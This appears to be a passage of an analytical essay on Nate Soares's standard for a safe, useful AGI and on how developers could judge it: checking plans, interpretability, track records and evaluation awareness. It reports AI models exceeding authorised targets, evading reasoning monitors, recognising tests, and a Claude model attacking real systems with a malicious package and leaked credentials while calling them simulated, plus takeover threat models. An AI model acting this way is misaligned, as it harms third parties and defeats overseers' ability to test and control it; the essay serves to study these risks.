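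### An AGI made of virtual humans

Soares suspects that anyone who gets the risk below 50% will have done it by keeping the AGI weak. One LessWrong commenter proposed an exception, an AGI that is "basically just virtual humans". The commenter quoted Yudkowsky's 2018 remark about trusting people like Christiano and Shulman with the keys to the universe, and suggested that many fast digital minds with characters like theirs could be both safe and extremely useful. Their makers might even leave out envy and the drive for status, though another reader doubted that anyone could separate the drive for status from the wish to be able to do things.

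The main reply was that this assumes the problem is already solved. Anyone who can build a mind with human values from scratch already knows how to put human values into an AI, which is most of what alignment researchers are trying to learn. Someone answered that engineers can copy what they don't fully understand, as the Wright brothers did when they watched birds bank and then warped the wings of their aeroplane.

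The copying argument works best for whole-brain emulation. A sufficiently faithful copy of Christiano would have Christiano's values even if nobody could say what they were or how his brain stores them. So emulation could provide a safe and powerful mind without a solution to alignment, which is why Bensinger listed it separately from AGI. But the person who made the main reply strongly doubted that brain uploads would arrive before AGI, and O'Gara doubted it too, because emulation would probably require experiments on human brains.

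### Carlsmith's weaker demand

Some writers keep the demand for usefulness but ask for less than a pivotal act. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines "victory" as achieving two goals. One is to avoid a loss of control, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead. The other is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.

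In Carlsmith's terms, people *solve* the alignment problem if they achieve victory, build superintelligent agents and can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities. If they never build such agents, they have *avoided* the problem. That can still be a victory if they get the benefits from something else, such as narrower AIs, AIs that are only somewhat better than humans but run fast, or emulated human brains. Safety without the benefits is a "costly non-failure", which Carlsmith would accept if necessary. A world of sponges would be a costly non-failure for as long as it lasted.

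Carlsmith deliberately does not require anyone to end the acute risk period. Somebody could solve alignment in his sense even if a rogue AI were already loose or less cautious developers held most of the power. He wants to focus on the technical problem, and he treats aligning a superintelligence as separate from doing something with it. He also finds some ways of stabilising the world scary in themselves, such as large amounts of top-down control.

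He most wants advanced AI to help with the transition. It could help people make the next AIs safe, deal with incautious developers and coordinate with one another. He thinks AIs well short of superintelligence might provide much of this help. Such an AI would fall between the sponge and the GPU burner, since it could not stop the other developers by itself but could make people better at stopping them.

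Yudkowsky largely discounts such an AI, partly because he expects AI to pass quickly through the range of roughly human ability. If people instead have several years to work with AIs in that range, they could get a lot of help before anyone builds something far more dangerous. A LessWrong commenter similarly complained that the case made in a later MIRI document, *The Problem*, effectively depends on such very fast progress.

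### From a pivotal AGI to an international halt

MIRI now asks for the ban that Bensinger called impossible in 2022. The change was public by 2023, when Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, demanded an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. MIRI's *The Problem* followed in February 2025. The LessWrong version, from that August, lists Bensinger first among its authors, who include Soares.

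MIRI wants a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence until people can align it. As a start, it wants governments to build an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, restricting advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored locations, and agreeing in advance how to shut that work down. The proposal is very close to the ban Bensinger described in 2022, and Yudkowsky's questions to Critch about monitoring and unwilling countries now apply to MIRI as well.

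MIRI calls a ban "a large ask" and warns that clear evidence of danger may not produce the political will for one. But it has become very pessimistic about the alternative. It thinks that aligning a superintelligence could take several generations of researchers, and that even a well-funded crash program would probably fail to identify a solution that works. It also rejects the idea that the "right" people just need to build superintelligence before the "wrong" ones do, and a pivotal act depends on a very similar idea. MIRI still thinks harmlessness is too little to ask of an AI. Like Byrnes, it points out that a superintelligence sealed off from the world would be harmless but useless.

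Soares has asked for the same thing in his own name. In September 2025, Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed in *Will AI Kill Us All?* how the United States, China and other countries should band together to stop superintelligence. In October 2025, Politico described his request as "a global ban on advanced AI research", as quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Nate Soares*. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) writes that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. This warning applies even to a careful team that means to use its AGI to save the world.

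### What a treaty would leave of the condition

If a treaty worked, people would carry out the very large act that Soares had assigned to the AGI, so nobody would need an AI powerful enough to do it. Weak AI would also stop being useless in Yudkowsky's sense. A developer could sell modest, harmless systems without leaving the world to a more reckless competitor, because the treaty would restrain that competitor.

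But the treaty would have to last a long time, and it would get harder to enforce. Suppose that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a dangerous AI every year. After ten years, a developer would need only about a thousandth as much, so inspectors would have to look for projects a thousand times smaller. This is Yudkowsky's old point that restraint only delays dangerous AI unless software progress stops too. MIRI researchers have drafted an agreement that tries to slow that progress by banning dangerous research, as well as limiting the size of training runs. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they admit that new methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

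In September, Barrett (2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*) reported on proposed US legislation that would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. By MIRI's reasoning, such a law would not be enough even if a few close allies copied it, because developers elsewhere could continue.

The bill also goes further than MIRI in one respect, since MIRI wants the halt to end once people know how to align a superintelligence. Soares's usefulness condition would then apply again, but it would be easier to meet. The first AGI built under a working treaty would not have to defeat any rivals, and its developers could wait until the risk was far below 50%. The AGI would still have to be capable enough to help bring about the very good long-term future that Soares wants. A permanent ban would remove the condition,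 but it would also rule out the superintelligences that he thinks humanity must eventually build.

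## Judging whether an AGI would meet the standard

Developers who could wait until the risk was far below 50% would still need a way to know when it was. Soares took up that problem in a November 2022 post that he thought probably wasn't quite right. He asks the reader to imagine being about to launch an AGI, with at least 50% confidence that it will carry out a pivotal act and end the acute risk period in a good way, and then asks, "Why do you think you know that?"

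Judging whether an AGI would meet Soares's standard is harder than judging whether it is safe by his definition, because the standard also includes his usefulness condition.

Soares thinks most alignment proposals give one of three reasons to believe an AGI would meet the standard: people have checked its plan, they understand its thinking, or they have watched it do many similar tasks without disaster. He considers all three roughly doomed, though he is least sure about the second.

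### Confidence without proof

As in October, Soares does not ask for proof, and says that looking for it "would be crazy". In the version of his essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky also says he is not talking about "provable" alignment or absolute certainty. He wants only "justifiable cause to believe" that a pivotally useful AGI will not kill literally everyone.

Other researchers want something close to proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Stuart Russell, proposes that developers write down a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the model of the world is right. The guarantee can be a limit on a probability rather than a certainty. Soares would accept a well-founded judgement that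 the risk is below 50%, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues would want to derive the number.

Writing the proofs has become much easier since then. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been announced in November, produced with Anthropic's Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But a guarantee about an AI also needs an accurate model of the world and a definition of harm, and better theorem-proving supplies neither. Engineers might be able to provide both for an AI that runs part of a power grid. An AGI that had to stop every other developer would act almost everywhere, on people and machines that nobody knows how to model. Nobody has produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose frontier model, and developers still rely on tests and monitoring.

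### Checking the plan

Output evaluation means trusting an AI because people have checked the plan or product it delivers. If they know precisely enough what will happen, the AI's motives don't matter. A proof in Lean is an ideal case. Mathematicians have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind, but they don't have to consider the AI's motives for writing the proof.

Soares doubts that people could check a plan for ending the acute risk period in this way. He imagines an AGI that delivers its plan as an enormous string of bits to be sent to its motors. When people decode the string, they find instructions for making long strands of DNA. The strands supposedly code for a protein factory, which can supposedly be used to build a general-purpose nanofactory. Reviewers would have to confirm that the plan does all of this and nothing else.

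He also thinks that a real plan would look "less like a story and more like a tree". The AGI might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results and then choose its next steps. Anyone who approves this plan is approving decisions that the AGI has not made yet. Checking the plan is therefore not enough, and they also have to trust the AGI's thinking and its idea of what is good.

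In one reply, a commenter on the EA Forum page *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* suggested settling for a narrow AGI that would help solve alignment or "flip the board". People would withhold enough information about the physical world and human biology to stop it from modelling the world well enough to take over, and would use only solutions they could verify or test.

The advice to use only what people can verify works well for problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, but a pivotal act doesn't seem to be one of them. Hiding information from an AGI while keeping it useful is harder, since an AGI that must stop other developers needs to know a great deal about the world they work in. Yudkowsky also points out that developers train their systems on terabytes of internet text, and he thinks an AI much smarter than humans could probably influence the world just by producing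 outputs that people look at. The commenter's plan therefore looks most promising for an AI that helps with alignment research, if people can tell good alignment research from bad.

### Understanding the mind

With cognitive interpretability, people trust an AGI because they understand the thinking that produced its plan. They may not know exactly what it will do, but they know which kinds of solution it searched through and are confident that it never considered killing anyone.

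Soares objects that developers train minds rather than building them piece by piece, and understand very little of what goes on inside. He also expects things to go wrong by default, because an AI with almost any goal has reasons to gain resources and avoid interference. He doesn't think the people around AI development are doing nearly enough to prevent that.

Some proposals try to get this understanding partly from experience. As Soares roughly understood it, Christiano's earlier plan was to assemble an AGI's thinking from small pieces that resemble short human thoughts. People could compare these pieces with real human thoughts and test many times that they work as intended. Soares asks how anyone would combine such pieces into a system that can build nanotechnology for a good purpose, and how they would know that the same system could not build nanotechnology that kills everyone. He also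 doesn't expect the first AGI to have a structure that suits this approach.

Researchers can now read more of what happens inside a model than they could in 2022. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns a language model's internal activity into text. One module turns a list of numbers recording part of the model's state into a written description, and a second module tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry information about the state. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

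This is a good answer to the claim that trained minds must stay opaque. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, which is one reason Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods. Finding one belief also falls far short of what Soares asks for, which is enough understanding to rule out a lethal plan.

Interpretability researchers have largely stopped aiming for complete understanding. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work, but now favours research likely to help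 with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. Anthropic already uses some of these tools in its monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Lindsey's reason for urgency also supports Soares. The easiest way to follow a model's thinking has been to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

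Interpretability may still work on a far stronger AGI. A tool that usually detects hidden intentions could be enough for 50% confidence, even if nobody can explain the rest of the network. However, researchers have tried such tools only on models too weak to end the acute risk period, and a stronger AGI might think in ways the tools do not capture.

### Relying on a track record

Heavy precedent means trusting an AI because it has done many similar tasks without disaster, which is how people come to trust most technology. Developers run it, correct what goes wrong and run it again, until the next task looks much like those it has already done well.

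After its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

A model that gets through 100 independent runs without failing could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More runs without a failure would lower that figure, but only for tasks like the ones in the test. A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

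Soares objects that a pivotal act has no safe equivalent to practise on. He could not think of one, and had not heard a realistic proposal from anyone else. An AGI that kills nobody in a toy world might still kill people in the real one, because an AGI clever enough to design technology that melts every GPU is probably clever enough to notice when it is "playing for keeps". Once it suspects it is in a toy world, it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are.

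Yudkowsky uses the term "first critical try" for the first time anyone operates an AI at a level of intelligence where a misaligned system would kill everyone. Until then, developers can learn from weaker systems and recover from their mistakes, but from then on a sufficiently bad mistake leaves nobody alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible in principle. He guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The difficulty is finding those ideas without the failures that would normally reveal them.

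Good behaviour must therefore carry over from safe training conditions to very different, dangerous ones. Yudkowsky gives a rough argument that many problems will first appear late. One problem he expects is that an AI will deceive its programmers by looking more aligned than it is. If this deception appears about as early as the average problem, then around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it.

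Researchers can respond by provoking problems early, in models too weak to do much harm. Yudkowsky accepts that this helps, as long as they foresee the right problems, produce them in the laboratory and find solutions that still work later. He thinks that doing this for all the really dangerous problems sounds hard. But his standard is close to perfection, and Soares asks only for even odds. Catching most of the problems early might be enough, if the rest are unlikely to be lethal.

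### What a passed test is worth

A made-up example shows how much depends on whether a dangerous AGI can recognise a test. Suppose that developers start out 90% sure that their AGI is lethal, and that a harmless AGI would always pass their tests. Let *t* be the chance that a lethal one passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an AGI which has passed is lethal is

0.9*t* / (0.9*t* + 0.1)

If a lethal AGI passes only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the risk from 90% to 31%, which is within Soares's standard. If it always passes because it recognises tests, the risk stays at 90% after a pass. If it passes one time in nine, the risk after a pass is exactly 50%, the limit of Soares's standard.

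Now suppose that the lethal AGI always passes when it recognises the test, and otherwise still passes 5% of the time. It has to recognise the test only about 6% of the time to push the risk back up to 50%. Adding more tests helps if they fail for different reasons, but not much if the AGI recognises all of them.

How strict the test must be also depends on the initial estimate of the chance that the AGI is lethal. Someone who starts at 99% needs a test that a lethal AGI passes at most once in 99 attempts, while someone at 50% or below already considers the standard met.

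Developers can't measure *t* directly because they have no lethal AGIs to try their tests on. They can, however, build deliberately misaligned models and see whether auditors detect the misalignment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this and found that AI agents with their tool did better than those without it. But the misaligned models are weak, and their flaws are ones that somebody thought to put in.

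Developers can also raise *t* by accident. If they train a failing model until it passes, they may remove only the signs that the test detects and not the danger itself. Soares had this in mind when he said he would take little comfort from an AGI whose makers had trained "blatantly adversarial-looking behavior" out of it after a few incidents in a sandbox.

### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief that it is being tested, or its ability to tell when it is. Soares could only predict it in 2022, but developers now measure it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

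According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which examines AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that the older model, GPT-6 Astra, already showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. If a lethal AGI recognised tests that often in the example above, a pass would lower the risk only from 90% to about 80%. The figure is just an illustration here, because a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour.

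OpenAI and Apollo Research make a similar distinction. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Metagaming does no harm in itself, but a model would have to do it before it could get around safeguards. They separate this from the narrower and more worrying case in which a model acts better because it knows that people are testing its alignment.

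Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, which he considers losing ground because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve. A rise between two models is not enough evidence for "always", but the trend is in the direction Soares predicted. It weakens heavy precedent most, because that approach depends on the model treating the practice like the real thing. OpenAI's finding does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra has dangerous goals to hide, or that a far stronger AGI would.

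### Models that called the real world a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. In each case, the model was doing a cybersecurity exercise and had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the real internet.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the setting was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only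 when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later decided that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual pieces of the evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Tools that examine the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. So even with complete records of an incident and access to the model, Anthropic could not say for sure what the model had believed. This counts against relying on cognitive interpretability before a launch, at least with today's tools.

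The incidents also weaken the case for relying on heavy precedent. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, partly because nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. An internal research model did better, and stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so anyone who had seen only the original run would have judged it far too favourably.

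Still, Soares predicted a somewhat different failure, in which an AGI behaves well in tests and turns on people when the stakes are real. Mythos 5 did harm while calling the real world a test, and stopped when it could no longer call it one. If other models behave like this, some tests will make them look more dangerous than they are. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. It attributes the incidents to recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence to justify continuing. A far stronger AGI with the same faults could do enormous damage without wanting to kill anyone, but these incidents are little evidence of whether such an AGI would have hostile aims.

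### If no single AGI can take over

Soares admits that his pessimism depends heavily on the assumption that an early AGI will be able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He gives two reasons for this assumption. The world looks "brittle" to him, because technologies such as nanotechnology could quickly upset it, and he thinks the main obstacle to such technologies is a lack of good thinking, which an AGI would supply. He knows that many others expect a slower and smoother transition, in which the most capable AGI is never able to dominate everyone else. He cannot picture how that would go and asks readers to send him detailed stories.

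If they are right, all three of his answers look better. Developers could check an AGI's plans using slightly weaker AIs that they already had reason to trust. Interpretability researchers could adapt their tools to each new model. Most importantly, the track record would include work with real stakes, and developers could learn from failures that hurt people without killing everyone.

Anthropic has already rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulated test and added tests of this kind to its pre-release checks. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always said first that the setting was simulated, which in this case was true, so Anthropic is wary of assuming that they have improved as much in the real world.

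Gradual progress would not remove the first critical try altogether. At some point the AIs in use might become able to take over together, even if none could do it alone. Their earlier good behaviour would all come from before they had that ability. Developers would reach that point with much more relevant experience than Soares expects, but they might not recognise it, and they could not learn how all the AGIs would behave together by testing one at a time.
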